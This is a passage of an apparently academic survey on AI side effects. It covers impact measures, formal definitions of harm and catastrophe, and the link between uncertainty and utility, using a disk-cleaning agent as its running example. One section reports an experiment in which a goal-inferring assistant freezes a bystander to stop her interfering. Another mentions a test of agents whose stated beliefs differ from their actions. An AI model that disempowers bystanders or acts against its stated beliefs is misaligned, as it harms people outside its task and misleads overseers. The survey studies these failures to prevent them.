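What counts as a change depends on how the designer describes the world. If the disk agent's states record only the amount of free space, deleting a folder is reversible, because the agent can fill the space with other data. If the states include the time, nothing is reversible. Relative reachability also averages over states, so a designer who describes files in more detail than calendars gives files more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from people, which would make the measure depend on human values.

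Lindner and colleagues argue that in chaotic environments, any ordinary action leads to a different detailed state. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one may let it do real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed solving this with coarse variables, so that small differences disappear. Lindner and colleagues reply that some coarse variables, such as the weather, are also chaotic, and that an advanced AI may do better by changing its own description of the world, in which case the designer would no longer choose the variables.

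Attainable utility avoids part of this problem, because a change in the weather matters only if it affects how well the agent could pursue its goals. But the penalty depends on which goals are listed. If the disk agent had three goals about storing new files instead of one, with the same values, the penalty for archiving would rise from 0.7 to 1.9 and the penalty for deleting from 1.8 to 3.4. The choice of goal also mattered in SafeLife. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned auxiliary reward with a random function of the screen, the agent caused as many side effects on the removal task as an agent with no penalty.

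### Larger environments

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because computing them requires observing states, which an agent in the open world often can't do. Exact relative reachability certainly can't be computed there, because it compares every pair of states, and a world with a billion states would need a billion billion values. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without a person, since an agent can always observe its own actions. This assumes that designers can recognise and exclude single actions that are dangerous, but the same command can delete temporary files or the only copy of the payroll.

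Attainable utility needs one learned value function per goal instead of a value for every pair of states, and the SafeLife experiments show that it can work in a world with far too many states to list. But SafeLife has a clearly defined "do nothing" action, and the agent could practise for millions of steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes the need for learned value functions by using arbitrary scoring functions instead. In principle, a language model could supply the scores. It might estimate the chance of recovering an old file as 1.0 if the disk agent does nothing, 0.9 if it archives the folder and 0 if it deletes it. The penalty would be only as accurate as those estimates, and chat models' probabilities have so far been more reliable for ranking answers than as numerical estimates.

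## When is an effect a harm, and when is a harm a catastrophe?

A large effect need not be bad. A surgeon who removes a tumour makes a drastic, irreversible change that the patient welcomes. A measure of change can't distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones unless it includes some information about what people value, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

Designers turned to impact measures to avoid having to list everything people care about, which is a practical reason to leave values out of the measures. The argument for including values is that an agent can notice a change without knowing that anyone minds. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), for example, an agent observes the scratch it made on a wall but doesn't know the scratch is undesirable, so it may not try to avoid making another.

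Some researchers compromise by looking at what other people can do instead of what they want. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by their effect on the agency of others. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adjusts an agent's reward according to how well others in the environment can expect to do in future.

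Part of the disagreement is about what the measure is for. A penalty on change can restrain an agent whose objective is wrong, even if nobody knows exactly how it is wrong. But it can't determine whether an action harmed somebody, because harm is bad for a particular person, and defining it requires some account of that person's utility.

### Harm compared with a default action

On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Someone first chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment. If action a led to outcome y, then

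harm = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y* ranges over the outcomes the default action might have produced in the same case, and U is the affected person's utility. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Because of the maximum, a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent recovery rate (for treatment 1, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), yet Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

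The harm calculation assumes that patients have three independent traits. Half are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Patients who die after treatment 1 are resistant and not robust, so they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy, including the half who are robust and would have recovered without treatment.

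| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |

Benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for both treatments, which is the improvement over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To change this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

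In a model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent.

However, recovery rates alone don't determine the harm. The 10 percent figure depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of robustness. If only frail patients had the allergy, treatment 2 would kill nobody who would have recovered without it. If only robust patients had it, the figure would be 20 percent. The recovery rates would be the same in all three cases, and nobody can observe one patient both with and without the treatment. An agent that measures harm this way therefore needs a causal model of individual cases, and any error in the model carries over to the measurement.

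A penalty on risk is not a substitute for a penalty on harm. Suppose Alice invests $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make an extra trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. If the assistant maximises the average return minus a penalty for variance, it never makes the extra trade. It rescales the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large, because the penalty applies equally to losses the market causes and losses the assistant causes. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm makes the trade, because the trade can never leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had left her investment alone.

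Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the best policy for that objective needlessly harmful, as long as the person's utility depends to some degree on outcomes. That is, another action would do less expected harm with no loss of expected utility. Retraining the agent in the new conditions doesn't help, because the harmful policy is still the best one for that objective.

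### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The utility of the outcome is below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

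The default distinguishes harming someone from failing to help. A waiter who gets no tip is always worse off than if the diner had tipped. Beckers and colleagues would say that the diner harms the waiter in the United States, where tips are expected income, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Richens and colleagues get the same answers by changing the default action. With either definition, somebody has to judge what people can reasonably expect.

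Whether an action strictly harms someone also depends on which alternatives were available. Suppose an autonomous car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If its only alternative was to do nothing, Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he would have avoided both obstacles, then it strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle whether the car had that second option, but it shows that this is what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about.

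*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm by taking the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome, then subtracting the utility of the actual outcome. It uses whichever alternative gives the largest difference. By this standard, treatment 2 harms 20 percent of patients, and treatment 1 harms the 16 percent who die after receiving it but whom treatment 2 would have saved (0.2 × 0.8). Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less beneficial for these patients, and would call it harmful only if it were worse than no treatment.

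The 20 percent is everyone treatment 2 kills, including the 4 percent of patients (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4) whom the disease would have killed both without treatment and with treatment 1. It may seem odd to say that the treatment harmed people who would have died anyway, but not counting them as harmed has its own problems.

### A second cause

Suppose the disk agent deletes a folder that its owner needs, but a clean-up script would have deleted it a minute later. The owner would have lost the folder anyway, so the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero. By the same formula, if two programs were both ready to delete the folder, whichever went first would do no harm.

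Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by using a definition of causation that Halpern developed, which lets us hold other facts as they actually were while we imagine a different action. The script deleted nothing, because the folder was already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that the agent left the folder alone, the folder survives. The agent therefore caused the loss, and it harmed the owner if the default utility is that of having the folder. Beckers and colleagues give the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body.

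Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer with a more general formula that counts only some of the paths from an action to its result. If the formula leaves out the agent's effect on the script and counts only the direct effect on the folder, the harm is the full value of the folder. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever chooses the paths can tailor the answer.

Richens and colleagues reply that the choice is necessary because people ask different questions about harm. They compare two cases. In one, a thief steals one of Bob's two dollars before a rival can steal both. In the other, a shooter painlessly kills a captive to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, but many people would say that only the thief did harm. Reaching both judgments requires counting the direct effect of the theft and the total effect of the shot.

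They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition from Beckers and colleagues. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But the soldier lives if we imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sniper did not fire. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him.

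So neither definition gives acceptable answers when applied mechanically. Someone has to choose the paths for the one based on a default action, and under the one based on causation, an agent can be to blame for a death it could not prevent. The causal definition is also harder to compute, because it requires searching through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues accept that this is intractable in general but expect most models of harm to have few variables. Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses.

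### Baseline value and orthogonal value

A definition of harm doesn't say at what point a harm becomes a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points, both measured by the designer's true preferences:

- The baseline value, V∅, is the expected value of what happens from now on if nobody deploys the agent.
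- The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that is unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. An example might be a world in which every possible state is equally likely at each step.

An agent's performance V is its expected return. For a number η between 0 and 1, the performance is η-catastrophic if

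V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥)

The largest η that satisfies this condition is the share of the gap between the two reference points that the agent has destroyed. If people have built up most of the value in the world, performing at η = 1 amounts to undoing their work.

Theorists more often compare an agent's result with the best possible one, but an agent can fall far short of the best and still do good. Others compare it with the worst possible result, which only a malicious agent would aim for. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with an agent that pursues some other goal and does damage as a by-product, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest.

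They calculate both values for a 48 × 48 grid in which each square is a state of the world. One square is the most desirable and another the least, and each could be anywhere. People have already brought the world fairly close to the most desirable square and tend to move it closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from the improvements people would make later. The orthogonal value is 0 because a state chosen without regard to preferences is as likely to be near the least desirable square as the most desirable one. The table places four imaginary agents on this scale.

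| Effect of the agent | Expected return | Largest η |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up progress slightly | 8.0 | None, since this is above the baseline |
| Does minor damage | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| Freezes the world in its present state | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Makes the world unrelated to preferences | 0 | 1 |

The agent that freezes the world changes nothing, so an impact measure that compares the world with its starting state would give it a penalty of zero. On this scale, the agent is almost halfway to the orthogonal value because it prevents all future progress.

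But because V is an average, the scale can miss a rare disaster. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of a return of 8.0 and a 1 percent chance of a return of 0, its expected return is 7.92. That is above the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree under the definition.

The scale is also relative, so an agent that undoes a trivial achievement scores the same as one that undoes centuries of work. Marklund and colleagues admit that no path through their grid is obviously a catastrophe, but they argue that the definition matches intuition in richer worlds, such as the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks. By their count, a Python program that makes every arrangement of a billion blocks equally likely needs only about 12 symbols. Describing a city the designer would like, or one the designer would hate, should take many more, so the simplest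 distribution almost certainly produces neither. The orthogonal value is therefore bad but well above the worst case.

This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological, but leave open why simple states in ordinary languages are unlikely to be desirable. The values also depend on a prior that represents the designer's uncertainty, including about how to specify her own preferences. The definition is meaningless if the baseline value is below the orthogonal value, as it could be for people whose situation is already terrible. It also sets no threshold for η above which a designer should refuse to deploy an agent.

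### Loss of control by a bystander

Marklund and colleagues measure everything by one designer's preferences, but an agent can serve one person at another's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that help a user while a bystander tries to do something else nearby. It measures the bystander's control by her empowerment, the mutual information between her next few actions and the state that follows. Her empowerment is 2 bits if she chooses equally often among four directions that each lead to a different place, and 0 bits if the assistant has made her end up in the same place whatever she does.

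An assistant disempowers the bystander if her empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. This can happen even if nothing breaks and no state becomes unreachable. For example, if a door opens only when the assistant decides to open it, the bystander can still get outside, but her own actions no longer determine when. Relative reachability can miss this loss because it measures which states are accessible, regardless of whose actions lead to them.

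To test how often the bystander loses empowerment, Yang and colleagues generated random 5 × 5 grid rooms with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared elsewhere. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of 100 rooms in which the bystander lost empowerment.

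| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander, and the objective made a large difference once the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop them. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze her.

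The rates measure how often bystanders lost control, but not how much they lost. They also depend on the reference assistant. In one room, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left her there because the user didn't need that corner. A random assistant will sometimes free her by accident, so leaving her there counts as disempowerment. If the comparison were with no assistant, it would count only as a failure to help.

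Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 rooms where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of these rooms and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The sum also gives the two people equal weight, which is only one possible choice.

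### False beliefs and ignorance

An agent can also do harm by changing what people believe. McIlraith's talk *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023) uses the term in its title for changes to others' knowledge or beliefs that were not part of the agent's objective. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, a housemate who plans to have it after dinner now falsely believes it is still there. If someone changes a shared password, the other users no longer know it. Even a true belief can be harmful. A person who hears that the shopping mall is open may go there, unaware that it is full of people with a severe illness.

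A measure based on objects would mostly miss such effects. If the disk agent moves a folder to another server, all the files still exist, but the owner may not know where the folder is.

Not all of the uncertainty measures described earlier work when applied to the owner. If she has heard that the agent moved half of the folders, she might give a probability of 0.5 that hers is still in its old place. If she has heard nothing, she might wrongly give a probability of 1. Her entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second, which makes the false belief look better than the doubt. Squared error ranks them more sensibly, with 0.25 for the doubt and 1 for the false belief, because it compares her belief with the truth. But it would count the news about the mall as an improvement. To recognise that harm, an agent has to predict what the person will do with the belief and how well that will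 turn out for her.

McIlraith argues that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. If a passenger tells a driver to turn right, the driver may assume that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and hit one. McIlraith recommends that an agent consider how its actions will affect the future well-being and agency of others. The disk agent would then have a reason to leave a folder where it is if the owner would waste an hour looking for it. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in a paper also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, showed that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can, in certain cases, be extended in this way to some epistemic ones.

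## Can uncertainty and impact be measured independently of each other?

Measuring harm requires somebody's utilities as well as a record of what changed. If it also requires the agent's probabilities, and if measuring uncertainty requires utilities, then nobody can fully solve either problem without solving the other. Decision theory offers arguments for and against measuring the two independently, and the answer depends on what one wants to separate.

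### Bets and forecasts

The best-known argument for separation is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage began with an agent's preferences between acts, where an act is anything that fixes a payoff for each possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability p and a utility u such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

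v(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), where the sum runs over the states s and f(s) is the payoff of act f in state s.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that the theorem seems to determine both quantities. Only one p fits the preferences, and only one u does, apart from the choice of its zero point and unit.

The probabilities are inferred from choices between bets. Suppose the disk agent can bet either that the folder is in use or that someone will draw one particular ticket from a box of a hundred, with the same prize for winning either bet. If it is indifferent between the two, it assigns a probability of 0.01 to the folder being in use. The probability would be the same for any prize, which suggests that beliefs can be measured without knowing how much the agent values anything.

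Calibration gives a more practical argument. Simeone proves that if forecasts are calibrated, an agent that treats them as true does at least as well on average as any other agent that relies on the forecasts alone, whatever its utility function. To see why, take all the cases that receive the same forecast q. Because the forecasts are calibrated, each outcome y occurs in a share q(y) of these cases. An agent that always takes action a in them therefore earns an average of

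Σ q(y) · u(a, y)

This is also the expected utility the agent would calculate from the forecast, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one that does best across the group. An agent that sees only the forecast can't tell the group's cases apart, so it gains nothing by varying its action between them. The same is true of every other group, for any u.

One calibrated forecaster can therefore serve people with very different stakes. With the original utilities, the disk agent should archive a folder if the probability of use is above 0.0146. A firm that would lose 2,000 instead of 200 should archive it if the probability is above 0.0015. Both can use the same forecasts, which can be made without either figure.

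The guarantee covers only people who have no information besides the model's forecasts. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a doctor may notice things about a patient that are not in the model's inputs. In the extreme case, the doctor's own information settles the diagnosis and the model's is useless. The model's forecasts can still be calibrated in that case, but a doctor who followed them would be ignoring everything she knew.

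Exact calibration is also rare, and the stakes matter again when forecasts contain errors. If an agent's forecast of a yes-or-no event is off by ε, it miscalculates each action's expected utility by ε times the gap between that action's two payoffs. An agent that picks the wrong one of two actions therefore loses at most ε times the sum of their gaps in expected utility. The gap is 210 for deleting and 5 for archiving, so the disk agent can lose up to 2.15 from an error of 0.01. It loses 1.10 if it forecasts 0.01 when the true probability is 0.02.

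Now suppose that deleting a folder in use causes a loss of 200,000. An agent with a forecast of 0 would still delete it, and if the true probability were 0.01, the same error of 0.01 would increase the agent's expected loss by 1,997. A forecaster can ignore the stakes completely only if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, somebody has to know the stakes to judge whether the forecasts are good enough. Hullman and colleagues report that the expected calibration error limits the loss in any decision with bounded payoffs, but only loosely. They also report that the amount of data needed to achieve calibration over many possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

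### Uncertainty as expected loss

Entropy is the same whatever the agent has to decide, and some statisticians see this as a defect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, revives an idea from Morris DeGroot and Philip Dawid, who defined uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it makes the best choice its beliefs allow:

h(p) = min E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p, where the minimum runs over the actions a and ℓ(a, z) is the loss from taking a when the truth is z.

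Uncertainty measures based on scoring rules, such as entropy and variance, are the special case in which the agent's only action is to announce a forecast. An agent facing a different decision should use a different measure, so two agents with the same beliefs can have different amounts of uncertainty.

For the disk agent, it is convenient to measure loss against the best action in each state. Deleting is best if the folder is unused and archiving is best if it is in use, which gives these losses:

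| Action | Loss if unused | Loss if in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 202 |
| Archive | 3 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 2 |

The next table compares the least expected loss with entropy for several beliefs about the folder.

| Probability that the folder is in use | Entropy, in bits | Best action | Least expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | Delete | 2.02 |
| 0.0146 | 0.11 | Delete or archive | 2.96 |
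| 0.5 | 1 | Archive | 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Archive | 0.03 |

The two measures rank the beliefs 0.01 and 0.5 in opposite order. At 0.5, the agent has no idea whether anybody uses the folder, but it archives the folder, so at worst it wastes a little space. At 0.01, it is nearly sure that nobody does, but it deletes the folder, and a mistake would mean a loss of 202. The least expected loss peaks at the probability where the agent is indifferent between deleting and archiving, because the truth matters most to the choice there. It also equals what the agent would gain on average by learning the truth before acting, so it is useful for deciding how much to give up for information.

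The ranking depends on where the zero of the loss scale is set. If loss were utility with its sign reversed, the scores would be −7.90 at a probability of 0.01 and −4.50 at 0.5, which is the same order as entropy. But an agent certain that the folder was unused would then score −10 and one certain that it was in use would score −2, even though neither is uncertain. Measuring loss relative to the best action in each state gives both a score of 0. This adjustment changes neither which action is best nor how much an observation reduces the score on average, so these reductions are more meaningful than the score itself.

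A reasonable requirement for a measure of uncertainty is that learning something should never increase an agent's uncertainty on average, though a particular observation may. The least expected loss in a decision problem meets this requirement, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. *Changes in Utility as Information* notes that, under some regularity conditions, any measure that meets the requirement is also the least expected loss in some decision problem. Using entropy, whose definition involves no decision, therefore still amounts to choosing stakes, namely those of a forecaster who receives a logarithmic penalty and for whom "in use" and "unused" are interchangeable.

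The best prediction set also depends on the stakes. Simeone shows that an agent that wants to guarantee a certain utility with a probability of, for example, 95 percent needs only a suitable prediction set. But many sets contain the truth with that probability, and the best one lets the agent guarantee the highest utility, so whoever builds the set has to know the agent's utilities.

Measures that ignore the decision can still work well in practice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports simulations in which mutual information was often a poor estimate of how much a model's entropy would eventually fall with more data. In its experiments on choosing which examples to label, entropy estimated this fall better, yet mutual information led to better choices. The paper suggests this is because mutual information tracks what the model will learn from the next example, which is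 what matters when picking examples one at a time.

An agent's uncertainty, however it is measured, describes the agent's own expectations, which may be far from the truth. In the office where 20 percent of folders are in use, an agent that still believes only 1 percent are in use expects a loss of 2.02 from deleting, but the true expected loss is 40.4. The paper therefore calls for checking a model against outside data before trusting its uncertainty.

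### Predicted effects

Before an agent acts, it can only predict the impact of its action, and that prediction is no better than the agent's model. Turner and colleagues designed attainable utility to work even when the agent isn't given the right goals, but attainable utility is an expected value, so the agent still needs a good model to calculate it.

An agent can also learn attainable utilities by trial and error. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that for a finite set of states and actions, the learned penalty converges if the agent keeps exploring forever. Until then, the penalty partly reflects the agent's ignorance. If all its estimates start at zero, every action, including deleting the payroll, initially has an estimated impact of zero.

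Even an agent with a perfect model has to decide how to measure impact when outcomes are random. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise or lower the attainable utility of some goal by 10. The average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 10. The standard attainable utility penalty compares expected values, so it averages before taking the absolute value. The table shows how this order affects the result and includes a measure that counts only losses.

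| Measure | Even chance of +10 or −10 | Certain +10 | Certain −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the average change | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average absolute change | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss | 5 | 0 | 10 |

With the standard penalty, an agent's ignorance can make an action look harmless. Suppose the direction of the change is already settled but the agent doesn't know it. The penalty is 0. If the agent then learns the direction, the penalty rises to 10, even though the action's effect is the same. The penalty would therefore be lowest for some of the actions the agent understands least.

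Averaging the absolute changes avoids this problem, but it requires a more detailed model. Suppose the attainable utility is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 whatever the agent does. If the agent simulates the future with and without the action, using separate random numbers, the two results will differ by 20 half the time and by 0 the other half. The average absolute change is then 10, even though the action has no effect. To get the correct answer of 0, the agent has to know that the same chance event would have happened in both futures. It needs the same knowledge to tell a vase it broke from one that a passer-by would have broken anyway.

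The early experiments provide little evidence about this choice. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability with an approximation that assumes a deterministic environment, where both orders of calculation give the same answer.

After an agent has acted, people can sometimes measure the impact without using probabilities. The benchmark of office tasks, for example, counts unauthorised changes without reference to the agent's beliefs. Such a measurement does not depend on the agent's uncertainty, but it comes too late to change the agent's choice. Even after the action, measures of harm that compare the result with what would otherwise have happened need a causal model.

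### Different beliefs, same choices

An agent's choices reveal only the product of its probabilities and utilities. We therefore can't get around these difficulties by working out each from what the agent chooses, even though Savage's theorem seems to allow it. The table compares the original disk agent, A, with another agent, B, which assigns ten times the probability to the folder being in use but gives only one eleventh as much weight to what happens if it is.

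| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the folder is in use | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Utility of deleting, if unused | 10 | 10 |
| Utility of deleting, if in use | −200 | −18.18 |
| Utility of archiving, if unused | 7 | 7 |
| Utility of archiving, if in use | 2 | 0.18 |
| Expected utility of deleting | 7.90 | 7.18 |
| Expected utility of archiving | 6.95 | 6.32 |

B's expected utilities are A's divided by 1.1. This is true for any action, not only these two, so A and B will always make the same choice. An observer can't tell whether an agent believes that disaster is rare and terrible or that it is fairly common and mild. In general, for any other distribution q that gives every state a positive probability,

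Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s))

An agent with probabilities q and utilities pu/q behaves exactly like one with probabilities p and utilities u, because the product of probability and utility is the same in every state. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the agent with q values the same payoff differently in different states.

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only if we assume that a payoff is worth the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a convention that the axioms don't imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if an agent has definite probabilities and obeys all the axioms, nobody can test whether those probabilities match the ones in Savage's model.

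The assumption affects ordinary bets too. Baccelli gives an example in the style of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who analysed the problem in 1990. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if a certain party wins an election and half a euro if it loses. A voter is indifferent between winning a dollar if the party wins and winning a dollar if it loses. Someone who assumes that a dollar has the same value either way will infer that she gives the party a probability of 1/2. In euros, the first bet pays one euro and the second pays half a euro. Someone who assumes that a euro has the same value either way will therefore infer a probability of 1/3, and no one can tell from her bets which currency to use.

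Losing a file somebody needs and losing a file nobody needs could be treated as different payoffs, each with a fixed utility. But this creates a problem for Savage's method, which relies on preferences over every combination of states and payoffs. The agent would have to rank an act that loses a needed file in the state where nobody needs it.

### Telling the two agents apart

The difference between A and B matters because they can behave differently once their information changes. If both agents learn that exactly 5 percent of folders on this disk are in use, A will archive and B will delete, because A switches to archiving at a probability of 0.0146 and B at 0.14.

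Karni and Schmeidler use this kind of evidence in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. Their theory determines both probability and utility from how an agent's preferences change when the agent receives new information about which state is likely. In the folder example, the information has to specify the probability itself. If both agents only see a clue that is twice as likely when a folder is in use as when it isn't, each doubles its own odds that the folder is in use, and they keep making the same choices.

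Another solution is to ask for hypothetical rankings. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) requires the decision maker to rank probability distributions over outcomes directly, as well as the available decisions. These rankings are enough to recover a unique utility, up to its zero point and unit. However, many of the comparisons involve distributions that nobody will ever face, so the answers are harder to check against behaviour.

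Researchers who have only behavioural data usually assume one quantity to infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how different serves affect their chance of winning. This was possible because it is safe to assume that professionals want to win. Without such an assumption, almost any explanation fits the data. Whatever the agent believes, an observer can reproduce any pattern of behaviour by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Explanations that fit past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment, although the survey notes that some predictions are the same under all of them.

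Experimenters can control the rewards instead. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares people with ChatGPT on judging which of two cages a sample came from. The study assumes that, apart from random errors, a subject chooses cage A when it thinks A is more likely than not. Under this assumption, it proves that choices reveal beliefs if the experiment includes prior probabilities close to 0 and 1. In practice, it can be hard to tell when a subject reasons correctly but chooses erratically.

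The same difficulty appears in work on language models. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that a realistic number of choices under uncertainty provides little information about a model's beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. The choices do show how consistently the model favours options with a higher expected utility.

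Another way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask what it believes, but its stated beliefs may not drive its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether they do. If they do, then among cases with the same stated belief, other facts shouldn't help predict the model's action. The test still works if the model is risk-averse, but it assumes that those other facts don't affect the stakes. A model that gives a payroll folder and a holiday folder the same 0.01 probability of being in use, and archives only the payroll folder, would fail the test even if its stated beliefs were honest.

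Baccelli shows that beliefs can sometimes be recovered from choices alone if the agent does not maximise an ordinary expected utility. Suppose an agent treats both 0.01 and 0.1 as possible probabilities that the folder is in use, and judges each action by whichever makes it look worse. An observer who wants to explain its choices differently can multiply the utilities by λ₁ if the folder is unused and by λ₂ if it is in use, and divide the probabilities by the same factors. Both of the agent's distributions must still add up to 1:

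0.99/λ₁ + 0.01/λ₂ = 1

0.90/λ₁ + 0.10/λ₂ = 1

The first equation alone has infinitely many solutions. One of them, λ₁ = 1.1 and λ₂ = 0.1, gives agent B, apart from a change of unit. The two equations together have only one solution, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, which is the original description. The same argument works whenever the set contains at least as many independent distributions as there are states.

Baccelli acknowledges that the success is limited. The argument rules out utilities that depend on both the state and the agent's action. The recovered set of probabilities may also reflect the agent's caution as much as its beliefs, since a cautious agent might act on a wider range of probabilities than it considers plausible.

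### Uncertainty about values

So far the utilities have been certain, but an agent can be unsure of those too. Suppose the disk agent thinks the utility of deleting a folder in use is equally likely to be −200 or −400. The average is −300, so deleting has an expected utility of 6.90, slightly worse than archiving at 6.95. If the agent could learn the right figure, it would delete if the figure was −200 and archive if it was −400, for an average of 7.425. Learning the figure would therefore be worth 0.475, even though the agent would know no more about whether the folder was in use. The loss-based measure should therefore include an agent's uncertainty about how much damage its actions would do, as well as its uncertainty about the facts.

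This calculation requires a common scale for the two views of the loss. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers cases in which the objectives conflict so deeply that no single ranking of outcomes is acceptable. The examples come from population ethics, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles can't all be true. In a simple version, the principles are roughly these:

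- Some population of people with very good lives is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- It is not worse to make everyone in a population better off and also add people whose lives are worth living.
- If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have an equal level of welfare slightly above that of the added people.
- It is better still if everyone in that equal population is slightly happier.

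The last three principles lead step by step from the population with very good lives to a huge population with lives barely worth living, and imply that the huge population is better. This contradicts the first principle, so any complete ranking of the populations violates at least one principle.

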